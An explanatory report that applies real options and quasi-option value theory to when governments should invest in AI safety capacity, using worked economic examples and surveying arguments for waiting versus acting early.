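# Real options and the timing of investment in AI safety capacity

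## What safety capacity is and why its timing matters

Safety capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the people, facilities, knowledge, equipment and legal powers that a society needs to find and reduce dangers from AI systems. It includes institutes that test new models, secure data centres, research programmes, and laws that require companies to report accidents. Most of it takes time to build, and funders can recover little of the money if the danger turns out to be small. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders must therefore choose whether to pay now for capacity that may prove unneeded, or wait until the risk is clearer and perhaps have the capacity too late. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, first for the conversion of wild land and later for factories. They use the term "real option" for the right, without the obligation, to invest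 or act at a later date.

The British government faced the problem in its October 2026 budget. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests leading models before their release. The budget also allocated £100 million to a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £70 million to a centre that will search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to automated cyber defences. A month later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said the budget included £500 million of new money for cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

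The government committed that money while its own experts were unsure how large the risk was. The AI Security Institute told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

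AI companies make the same choice on a smaller scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025. They had not shown that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, but their tests could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

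### What is sunk and what could be reused

A sunk cost is money that an investor cannot recover if the investment turns out to be unneeded. In his survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) traces most sunk costs to assets that serve only one firm or industry. A steel plant can only make steel, so when demand for steel falls, the plant loses value for every possible buyer. Trucks, computers and office equipment can move between industries, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Money spent on hiring and training staff is also partly sunk.

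By that test, the AI Security Institute is a mixed case. Its website lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release. The Institute can't recover past salaries or the months spent recruiting and training staff. The computers also serve other researchers, and anyone can use Inspect, the testing software the Institute publishes. Others can withdraw its access to unreleased models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Institute had resumed testing frontier models after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States.

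Legal powers cost the state little money, but the parliamentary time spent on them and whatever firms spend on complying cannot be recovered. Muncaster describes planned amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover loss of control over AI systems and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Much of the Bill would be useful even if AI posed no danger, since it requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, regardless of who or what carries them out.

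A rough division for the main kinds of capacity looks like this:

| Capacity | Sunk if the danger proves unreal | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Test institute | Past salaries, recruitment and training, tests for one specific danger | Computers, general test software, staff who can move to other technical work |
| Secure data centre | Design and hardening against hostile states, vetting of staff | Site, power supply, chips, protection against ordinary theft |
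| Chip tracking and monitoring | Development of special devices, cost of inspections | Shipment records, which also help to enforce export controls |
| Research programme | Grants, years of researchers' careers | Findings that make ordinary AI products more reliable |
| Legal powers | Drafting, parliamentary time, firms' compliance costs | Reporting duties that cover ordinary cyberattacks |
| Biological defences | Work on threats that only AI could create | Surveillance and medicines for natural outbreaks |

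Only the part of an investment that can't be recovered counts against building early. If a government buys a computing cluster for safety tests and universities would take it over, the government risks much less than the purchase price.

### Building capacity and restricting AI

Investing in safety capacity is a different policy from restricting AI development. A government can fund a test institute and leave companies free to train whatever models they like, whereas banning training above a certain size forgoes whatever good the forbidden models would have done while the ban lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt of this kind, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Someone could oppose such a halt and still support funding a test institute.

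Some capacity, however, exists to make a later restriction possible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that governments track AI chips, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and pursue diplomacy between the United States and China. These steps "do not constitute a halt", Barnett writes, but they would let governments restrain AI development if they ever judged it necessary. In options terms, paying for the tracking system buys the right to restrict later. Barnett calls the costs relatively small but gives no figure. A few of the recommendations, such as limits on direct chip sales to small buyers and export controls on chipmaking machines, also impose restrictions now, so the distinction between building capacity and restricting AI is not exact.

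The tools for such a regime are at very different stages of development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They judged that protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, still needs significant effort. They gave their lowest grade, for tools without working prototypes, to tracking chips' locations through secure features built into the chips. A government could therefore order inspections at fairly short notice, but those chips would have to be developed first. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledged that measures of this kind would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development, which is a drawback separate from the financial cost.

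### Why "now or never" is the wrong comparison

The net present value of a project is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, both discounted to today, so that a pound next year counts for somewhat less than a pound now. Business schools teach students to invest whenever this value is at least zero. Pindyck objects that this rule compares investing today with never investing. When the spending is irreversible and the decision can wait, the investor should compare investing today with keeping the option to invest later.

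Pindyck illustrates this with a factory that costs $800, can be built instantly, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, investing today has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386, because the firm avoids building a factory whose widgets would sell for $50. The $86 difference is the option value, the gain from being able to decide later with better information. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the income lost by waiting would exceed the value of the information, and the firm should build immediately.

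Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision maker learns about future returns by waiting. Environmental economists make the same point with quasi-option value, the value of future information that people can use only if they do not take an irreversible step now. For instance, learning next year that a forest holds valuable genetic material is useless if people have already cleared it. Fisher shows that option value and quasi-option value have the same formula in a simple two-period model.

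Information about AI risk comes from people running tests and collecting incident reports, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting infrastructure for that purpose. Some safety capacity, especially test institutes, therefore produces the information that a cautious finance ministry would want to wait for. A ministry that postpones all investment in safety capacity may know little more in two years than it does now.

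Waiting also makes sense only if acting later would still work. Pindyck mentions firms that cannot wait because a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. For safety capacity, whether waiting is possible depends on two lengths of time. Lead time (L in formulas, and "time to build" in economists' models) is the time from the decision to build a capacity until it works. Warning lead is the time from a warning clear enough to prompt action until the harm occurs. If the lead time is longer than the warning lead, a government that starts building when the warning comes will get its capacity after the harm.

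### A numerical example

The comparison becomes exact with a few numbers. They are illustrative, and for simplicity the example leaves out discounting.

A capacity costs C = 10 to build, all of it sunk. The danger is real with probability p = 0.3. If it is real, capacity that is ready in time averts a loss of B = 60. If it is not, the capacity has no use. Suppose also that the truth comes out before any harm occurs, and that a government could then build the capacity instantly. Its two plans have these expected values:

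- Build now: pB − C = 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8.
- Wait, and build only if the danger is real: p(B − C) = 0.3 × (60 − 10) = 15.

If the only choice were between building now and never building, the government should build, because building now is worth more than 0 and never building is worth 0. But waiting is worth 7 more than building now. This difference is the option value, and it equals (1 − p)C, or 0.7 × 10, the expected cost saved by not building if the danger proves unreal.

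The difference in value between waiting and building now does not depend on B, the size of the loss. If the averted loss were 6,000 instead of 60, building now would be worth 1,790 and waiting 1,797, so waiting would still be better by 7. As long as a government can count on a timely warning and instant construction, the scale of a possible catastrophe gives it no reason to build today. A low probability is also no reason to rule out building. If the choice were now or never, building would be worthwhile only if p exceeded C/B, which is one in six for the original loss of 60. Much public argument about AI risk takes this form, with one side calling the danger likely enough to pay for and the other calling it too remote. In the example, both sides should support waiting and being ready to pay if the warning comes.

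Waiting is worth 15 only if the government really will spend 10 when the warning comes. A government that uses uncertainty as a reason to drop the subject gets 0, the same as never building. The 15 also rests on the generous assumptions that the warning always comes and is never false, and that building in a hurry costs no more and takes no time. If the capacity came too late to avert anything, waiting would be worth 0, and building now, which is worth 8, would be better.

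### Four positions

People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about when to build. There are four main positions:

- Wait until the risk is clearer, since early spending gives up a valuable option; McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to hold back until benefits are twice the cost.
- Act before harm that nobody can undo, as Barnett advises, because clearer signals may come too late.
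- Let the lead time decide, which means building now whatever takes longer to build than a warning would allow, and leaving the rest for later.
- Invest in stages, so that each step buys the right to take or refuse the next, much as a firm in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, pays for a trial before it decides on full deployment.

Climate policy has the same division. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that global warming involves two irreversibilities: the unrecoverable cost of acting and the warming that builds up during a delay. Which should weigh more depends on how fast scientists learn and how fast the climate changes. In a teaching example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while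 early action is worth a premium when learning is slow and tipping points may come fast.

For AI, the corresponding questions are how much warning there would be and how long each safety measure takes to build. If the warning is short, it matters whether extra money can speed up the building, and whether governments can keep capacity on standby for years and still expand it when needed. Early work is worth more if its results still apply to later AI systems, while waiting is worth more if people would learn something useful in the meantime and if rival companies and states would leave them time to learn it. A further question is whether governments would pay for preparedness before a disaster, even when its expected benefits exceed its costs.

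## The case for waiting until the risks are clearer

People who want to wait argue that a government that commits money or passes a law today gives up the valuable option of deciding later. They can hold this view without believing that AI is safe. In the 1980s, economists worked out the value of such options for firms. Several writers on American technology policy now make a similar case against new AI laws, although most of them still want governments to prepare in other ways.

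### How far benefits must exceed costs

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which first appeared as a working paper in 1982 and then in a journal in 1986, McDonald and Siegel consider a firm that can pay a fixed sunk cost I, whenever it likes, for a project worth V. V is the present value of everything the project would bring in if the firm built it today. The firm knows today's V, but from then on V rises and falls at random. (Formally, it follows geometric Brownian motion, in which the percentage changes from one moment to the next are independent of each other.) The firm should not invest as soon as V exceeds I. It does best to wait until V reaches a higher level, V*:

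V* = I × β/(β − 1)

Pindyck gives the formula for β:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- σ is the volatility of the project, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- δ is the yearly cost of delay as a share of V. For a block of flats, it is the net rent that the owner collects and someone who merely holds an option to buy does not.

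If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing, and the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became.

If r and δ are both 0.04, the term (r − δ)/σ² is zero and β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). With a volatility of 0.2, σ² is 0.04, the square root is 1.5 and β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With a volatility of 0.4, β falls to about 1.37 and the required multiple rises to about 3.7. The next table also shows the results when delay costs twice as much.

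| Volatility σ | Factor β/(β − 1) if δ = 0.04 | Factor if δ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 0.2 and 0.3 conservative for many projects, so these are not extreme cases.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one. If a project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, and β = 2, investing now gains the firm nothing. If the firm waits until the project is worth 2, it gains 1, but the delay reduces the present value of that gain to (1/2)², or 0.25. Waiting until the project is worth 1.5 gives a present value of 0.5 × (1/1.5)², or about 0.22, and waiting until it is worth 3 gives 2 × (1/3)², also about 0.22.

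McDonald and Siegel meant the rule for governments as well as firms. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park, which they would build only if its benefits exceeded its costs by a margin, because nobody could restore the park afterwards. For safety capacity, V is the expected harm the capacity would avert, and I is the cost of building it. In the earlier example, V was 18 and I was 10, a ratio of 1.8. A government would wait if it required a ratio of 2 but build if it required only 1.4.

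Nobody can measure σ or δ for AI risk well enough to choose between those two factors. σ describes how far a government's own estimate will move as evidence comes in, so it can't be inferred from disagreement among experts. In the model, a government that expects its estimate to swing widely in either direction has a reason to wait, although people often cite uncertainty about AI as a reason to prepare at once.

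The result depends on some generous assumptions, including that the firm can wait forever and still find the project available. McDonald and Siegel relax this assumption in a variant where V may drop to zero at any moment, making the opportunity worthless. They show that a yearly chance of such a drop has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With a volatility of 0.2 and no expected growth in V, a 10 percent yearly chance lowers the factor from 2 to about 1.5. A disaster that struck before the safety capacity existed would be an event of this kind.

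More uncertainty does not always mean a longer wait. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book also sets out the model, which Wong calls canonical in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*. But Wong also cites Sarkar's 2000 finding that greater uncertainty can either encourage or discourage investment. Greater volatility raises the value a project must reach to justify investing, but it can also make the project reach that value sooner.

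### Why only the bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) used the same reasoning to explain why investment collapses in some years and booms in others, and introduced the "bad news principle". *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) restates the principle as saying that a firm's willingness to invest now depends on how bad the bad news might be, and not at all on how good the good news might be.

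If the news is good and the market booms, the firm that invested early and the firm that waited will both own the project and profit from it. Their outcomes differ only if the news is bad, because the early investor is then stuck with a project it regrets.

In Pindyck's widget factory example, waiting is worth $86 more than building at once. That difference would stay the same if the high price were $1,500 instead of $150, but would rise to $236 if the low price were $20 instead of $50.

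Bernanke's 1980 working paper turns this into a rule. The firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that it will regret investing, multiplied by the average size of the regret. List and Haigh tested the principle on students and professional traders and report in *Investment Under Uncertainty* that both groups' decisions broadly fitted it.

For safety capacity, the "bad news" is, oddly, that AI turns out to be harmless, because whoever paid for the capacity will then regret it. In the numerical example, this has a 0.7 chance of happening and would waste 10, so the government should build now only if delay would cost it more than 7. Delay cost nothing in that example because the warning always came in time. If delay might let the catastrophe happen, the loss of 60 becomes part of the cost of delay, and its size then affects when to build. Someone who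 argues for building this year because the stakes are enormous must therefore also show that building later might be too late.

People who want to wait must also show that the risks are likely to become clearer within a few years. Bernanke, like Fisher, sees no reason to wait if the uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon.

### The case against early AI laws

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the theory to legislation. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from the "pacing problem", the widening gap between fast technology and slow law. He thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise, though many people take the gap as a reason to hurry. A regulator that has not yet acted holds a real option, since it can use its authority now or keep it in reserve. When legislators weigh a new rule, they should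 count the flexibility they would lose along with the rule's immediate costs and benefits.

Rinehart also argues that this delay would do little harm, because existing law already covers much of what AI does. More than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents exist at the federal level. Regulators can order product recalls and protect consumers, and courts can draw on a long record of discrimination cases. Rinehart admits that the regulator's option to wait creates legal uncertainty for companies that use AI, which often lobby for clear rules. But badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to provide that clarity, could leave everyone worse off.

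Rinehart's only comment on existential risks is that "detection is more important than prevention". Detecting them requires people who can examine an AI model and tell whether it is dangerous. Rinehart does not say who should employ these people, but the remark is closer to an argument for a test institute than against one.

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, asked a House working group to override state AI laws that interfere with interstate commerce. If that proved too difficult, he suggested, Congress could temporarily ban certain new AI rules at every level of government. State and local legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, and Thierer expected small companies to struggle with fifty sets of rules. He argued that a pause would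 give new products time to develop and officials time to find out which problems deserve regulation.

Thierer cites two precedents. A 1998 law stopped states from placing special taxes on internet commerce, and a 2004 law held back federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the first permanent in 2016 and the second runs until 2028, so a pause meant to allow time for learning can evidently last longer than the learning takes.

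Thierer still favours a good deal of government activity during such a pause:

- enforcement of existing law on unfair business practices, civil rights and defective products
- targeted rules for particular sectors, as risks emerge
- technical standards that companies and other interested groups negotiate and keep revising
- closer oversight by Congress of the agencies that already regulate AI systems

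The comments take no position on public test laboratories. Thierer does not want Congress itself to wait, and told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress "needs to act promptly" on a national framework (R Street Institute, *Testimony in Review*, 2025). Frazier and Thierer (2026) kept to that theme in *Congress Should Lead On AI Policy, Not The States*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, oppose many of the same laws for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject cost-benefit calculations that start from a probability of catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The same objection applies to this report's numerical example if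 its p = 0.3 is read as an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also warn that early legal categories, such as "high-risk" industries, may freeze products and business practices that are still changing.

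Narayanan and Kapoor, however, favour preparing now. They list policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be, which they call "no regret" policies. These include research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They also ask governments to prepare to change course if AI does not develop as expected.

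Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is more urgent. They write that AI may take a long time to change the economy, but attackers do not have to wait for businesses to reorganise. They want heavy investment in security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological materials. They think voluntary tests of models before release could give defenders more time, if companies and governments do them well. They also warn that governments that fail to invest in such defences may be forced into harsher and less effective measures, so on this view, waiting to build capacity would leave them with fewer options.

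### From laws to laboratories

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock accept much of the case against early rules but argue against waiting to build capacity. They agree that governments are bad at predicting technology and that regulatory systems are hard to change. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken statute might stay in force for years. They use the same fact to argue against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Congress would probably not have reversed the ban or replaced it with a federal law, so the ban would also have removed options.

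Meanwhile, they want governments to start hiring experts, testing models, collecting information from developers and improving security at AI companies now. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on industry would be small. They say one reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

Several of the arguments for waiting are weaker when applied to a test institute than to a law. A law binds companies that had no say in its timing, and some of what it prevents, such as the launch of a product, never appears in any budget. The main cost of a test institute is its own budget, which a government can cut the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about freedom hardly applies to an institute, and they themselves contrast licences for AI models with public money for defences.

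Part of a laboratory is also reusable. Suppose that in the numerical example the government could recover 6 of the 10 it spent if the danger proved unreal. Building now would then be worth 12.2 instead of 8, while waiting would still be worth 15. The advantage of waiting would shrink from 7 to 2.8, which is the 0.7 chance that the danger is unreal multiplied by the 4 that the government could not recover.

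Existing law is a poor substitute for testing AI models. A court can order a company to compensate people harmed by its product, and a regulator can recall the product, but neither power helps a minister find out what an unreleased model can do. Thierer's learning period has a similar gap, because officials would learn little during it if nobody studied AI systems.

The cost of delay, δ in the formula, also differs between kinds of capacity. An institute that tests this year's models is useful in its first year, so its δ is high. In the table above, raising δ from 0.04 to 0.08 at a volatility of 0.2 lowers the required factor from 2 to 1.4. Equipment that governments would use only to enforce a future treaty has no use until they sign one, so its δ is low as long as a treaty seems distant and there would still be time to build the equipment.

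Winter and Bullock go much further. They would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping options open. Even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition, they argue, would justify a measure many times over. That shows that the measure is better than nothing, but not that a government should pay for it this year. Their better argument is that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. If they are right, the case for early spending doesn't depend on the stakes being unlimited.

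Some arguments for waiting still apply to capacity, including the concern that a government with a regulator may find things for it to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and propose closer oversight by elected politicians. They also leave new emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic as an apparent abuse of existing powers. The danger seems modest for a new testing institute, which can publish an unwelcome result but can't ban a model. It is greater for a system that tracks every advanced chip, because its purpose is to make later restrictions possible.

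A government can also build the wrong thing. If it buys a large facility to test for one danger and the real problem turns out to lie elsewhere, it will regret the purchase and recover only part of the money by reusing the building. This is the kind of regret that counts under Bernanke's rule. Hardware that fits only one type of chip carries the same risk. General skills, such as designing a fair test or investigating an accident, carry much less of it. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for large, specialised projects with no present use, provided that a government could still finish them after a warning.

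## The case for acting before harm that cannot be undone

The case for acting early uses much of the same theory as the case for waiting, but applies it to harm that nobody can reverse rather than money that a government cannot recover. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. They considered whether to develop wild land when its future value is uncertain. If people may later learn that the land is precious, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the value of developing it today.

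### Quasi-option value

Fisher's problem has two periods. In each one, a decision maker can preserve the land or develop it, and development is permanent. The second-period benefits depend on a fact θ, which the decision maker learns only when that period starts. B₁(0) and B₁(1) are the first-period benefits of preserved and developed land, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the second-period benefits, and E is the probability-weighted average.

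Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]. Someone who preserves the land can choose again after learning θ, so preserving it is worth:

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An ordinary analysis replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages and picks the better use today. It therefore values preservation at only:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The gap between the two is the quasi-option value:

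E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This is never negative. Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two uses is worth at least as much as either one, so its average must be at least as high as either average. (Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality.)

For example, suppose preserved land will be worth either 100 or 20 in the second period, with equal probability, and developed land will be worth 50. Developing now also brings in 20 during the first period. In an ordinary analysis, preservation is worth 60 and development 70, so developing looks better. But someone who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 75 on average. The extra 15 over the original value of preservation is the quasi-option value, and it is enough to reverse the decision. If preserved land were instead worth either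 100 or 60, it would be worth more than developed land in both cases, so learning its value could not change the decision and the quasi-option value would be zero.

The irreversible step with land is something people do, but irreversible harm from AI might come from a government's failure to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study this version of the problem using a lake that a government can protect by building a treatment plant. They call a period "critical" if starting to protect the lake would never be worthwhile after that period has passed. A government that did nothing in a critical period therefore can't use later news about the lake, whereas one that built the plant can let pollution resume if the lake turns out not to matter. The prospect of learning thus strengthens the case for acting in a critical period.

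If the damage becomes irreversible late enough that the government could still act in the next period, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. For safety capacity, the critical period would be the last one in which a government could start building and still finish before the harm occurs.

### Whether the two option values are the same

Fisher proved that quasi-option value equals option value as Dixit and Pindyck define it. Their option value is the difference between what an investment opportunity is worth if the firm can invest now or later and what it is worth if the firm must decide now. Fisher replaced the factory's income in their formulas with the benefits of land. The first-period terms cancelled, leaving the same expression as for quasi-option value, E[max] − max[E]. Fisher took this to mean that environmental economists could use the much larger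 body of results on financial options.

But the terms cancel only if waiting in the first period is the better choice in both calculations. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the proof relied partly on a faulty inequality and that the two values are equal only in special cases. Fisher conceded the point the same year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Traeger (2014) used a numerical example to show that the difference can affect decisions.

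The 2015 paper illustrates the difference with Pindyck's widget factory, doubling all the dollar amounts. Building now is worth $600. Committing today to build next year, whatever happens to the price, is worth $545. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the $600 from the $773 to get an option value of $173. Quasi-option value is the difference between the $773 and the $545, or about $227. The two values differ by roughly $55, which is what the firm would lose by postponing the factory for a year and learning nothing.

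Quasi-option value measures what the information is worth, without subtracting the losses from waiting for it. It can be positive even when a firm or government should build at once, so showing that more research would be informative is not enough to justify waiting. In the numerical example about safety capacity, both measures equal 7 because delay causes no losses and there is no discounting.

### Sunk costs against sunk benefits

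Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, puts both kinds of irreversibility into one small model. A government can adopt a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years and then decide. The policy has a sunk cost, but also what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, because it prevents pollution that would do lasting damage.

The policy costs K = $2 billion. Without it, industry emits N = 300,000 tons a year, and a fraction k = 0.02 of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. Every ton in the environment does θ₀ = $20 of damage a year. After T = 10 years, that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The discount rate is r = 0.04.

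If the government had to decide now or never, it should adopt the policy, because the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion. If the government waits, it will adopt the policy only if the damage rises to $30 per ton. Whether waiting is better depends on two amounts.

- The opportunity cost of acting now is K(1 − ½e^(−rT)), or $1.330 billion. A government that waits avoids paying $2 billion today and has only a one in two chance of paying it in ten years.
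- The opportunity benefit of acting now is the extra damage that waiting would cause. Emissions during the ten years account for Nθ₀(1 − e^(−rT))/[r(r + k)], or $0.824 billion. If the damage then falls to θ_L = $10 per ton, the government will let emissions continue, which adds ½Nθ_L e^(−rT)/[r(r + k)], or $0.419 billion. The total is $1.243 billion.

The cost is larger than the benefit, so the government should wait. But the difference is only $87 million, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer.

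| Case | Opportunity cost of acting now ($ billion) | Opportunity benefit ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year instead of 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Damage changes to $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Government can reverse the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

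Halving the decay rate makes each ton do damage for longer but leaves the cost of the policy unchanged, so acting now becomes the better choice.

Greater uncertainty has the opposite effect, even though the average damage is still $20 per ton. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy by year ten under either plan, so emissions after that are the same. Pollution left over from the first ten years does more damage than expected if the damage is high and correspondingly less if it is low, and these effects cancel out. The plans therefore differ only when the damage is low, because only the government that acted early has stopped emissions. The less harm those emissions would have done, the more that government will regret the policy. If they would have done none, the $0.419 billion disappears from the opportunity benefit. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle",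 after Bernanke's bad news principle, because whoever paid for the policy loses out when the news is good for society.

Deeper uncertainty on its own is a reason to wait, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, though Winter and Bullock cite it as a reason to build governance capacity now. Pindyck assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution, so in his model acting ten years late still prevents most of the later harm. But if a single event could do most of the damage, acting late might prevent none of it.

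The last row of the table is more relevant to safety capacity, because some of that capacity can be reused. The government should act now if it could later recover more than about 75 percent of the policy's cost.

### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

Later work showed that uncertainty and irreversible harm justify more caution only in some circumstances, although Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result can give the impression that they always do. Epstein (1980) gave a general condition, which is roughly that the prospect of better information justifies more caution today if it raises the average value of having been cautious. That need not happen when caution also has costs that nobody can recover.

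Kolstad (1996) studied greenhouse gases, where both irreversibilities are present. The gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and firms cannot recover the money they sink into equipment for reducing emissions. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarises Kolstad's work on the problem. If policy has no sunk cost, faster learning means that society should emit less now, but if part of the cost is sunk, faster learning could justify emitting either more or less. In the 1996 paper, the direction depends on how quickly the gases and the equipment decay, and on the expected benefit of reducing emissions.

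Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the effect also depends on people's utility function, which describes how much they value extra consumption when they are richer or poorer. A government's attitude to risk can therefore change the answer even if everyone agrees on the science.

Pindyck's simpler test in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) is that an irreversible harm should affect today's decision if it could plausibly prevent people from doing what they will later want to do. Emitting greenhouse gases passes this test if people may later wish they could remove more gas from the air than they emit. In another of Kolstad's models, which covers 200 years, warming is slow enough that society can always correct for emitting too much by cutting emissions a little more later. Only the sunk cost of equipment then matters, so the prospect of learning favours doing less in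 the near term.

None of these climate studies includes a catastrophe. Pindyck also describes a model by Clarke and Reed (1994) in which a disaster permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero. If pollution does not affect the disaster's yearly probability, people should pollute more now, because restraint would not make them safer. If the probability rises steeply enough with accumulated pollution, they should pollute less. Pindyck points out that such studies largely assume a catastrophe is possible rather than infer it from evidence.

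A possible disaster, however large, justifies spending on AI safety capacity only if that capacity would make the disaster less likely or limit the damage. Someone who wants to build a monitoring system for AI chips, for example, needs to explain which disasters it would prevent and how.

### Adopting AI while learning about its harms

Since 2023, economists have applied this theory to AI, asking how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful.

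Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster at an unknown date. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. For illustration, suppose the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 0.3, and that if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. Ten years without a disaster would lower that probability to about 0.14.

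Irreversibility enters when disaster strikes. Each sector that is using the new technology then has a probability η of being unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to stop students from using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. When the damage would exceed the benefits, a sector should adopt the new technology only if:

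extra output now > μ × λ × η × S

- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster.
- λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- S is the discounted loss from being stuck with the new technology afterwards.

If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero and a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Adoption is gradual because the sectors where damage would be smallest adopt first and the others wait for μ to fall.

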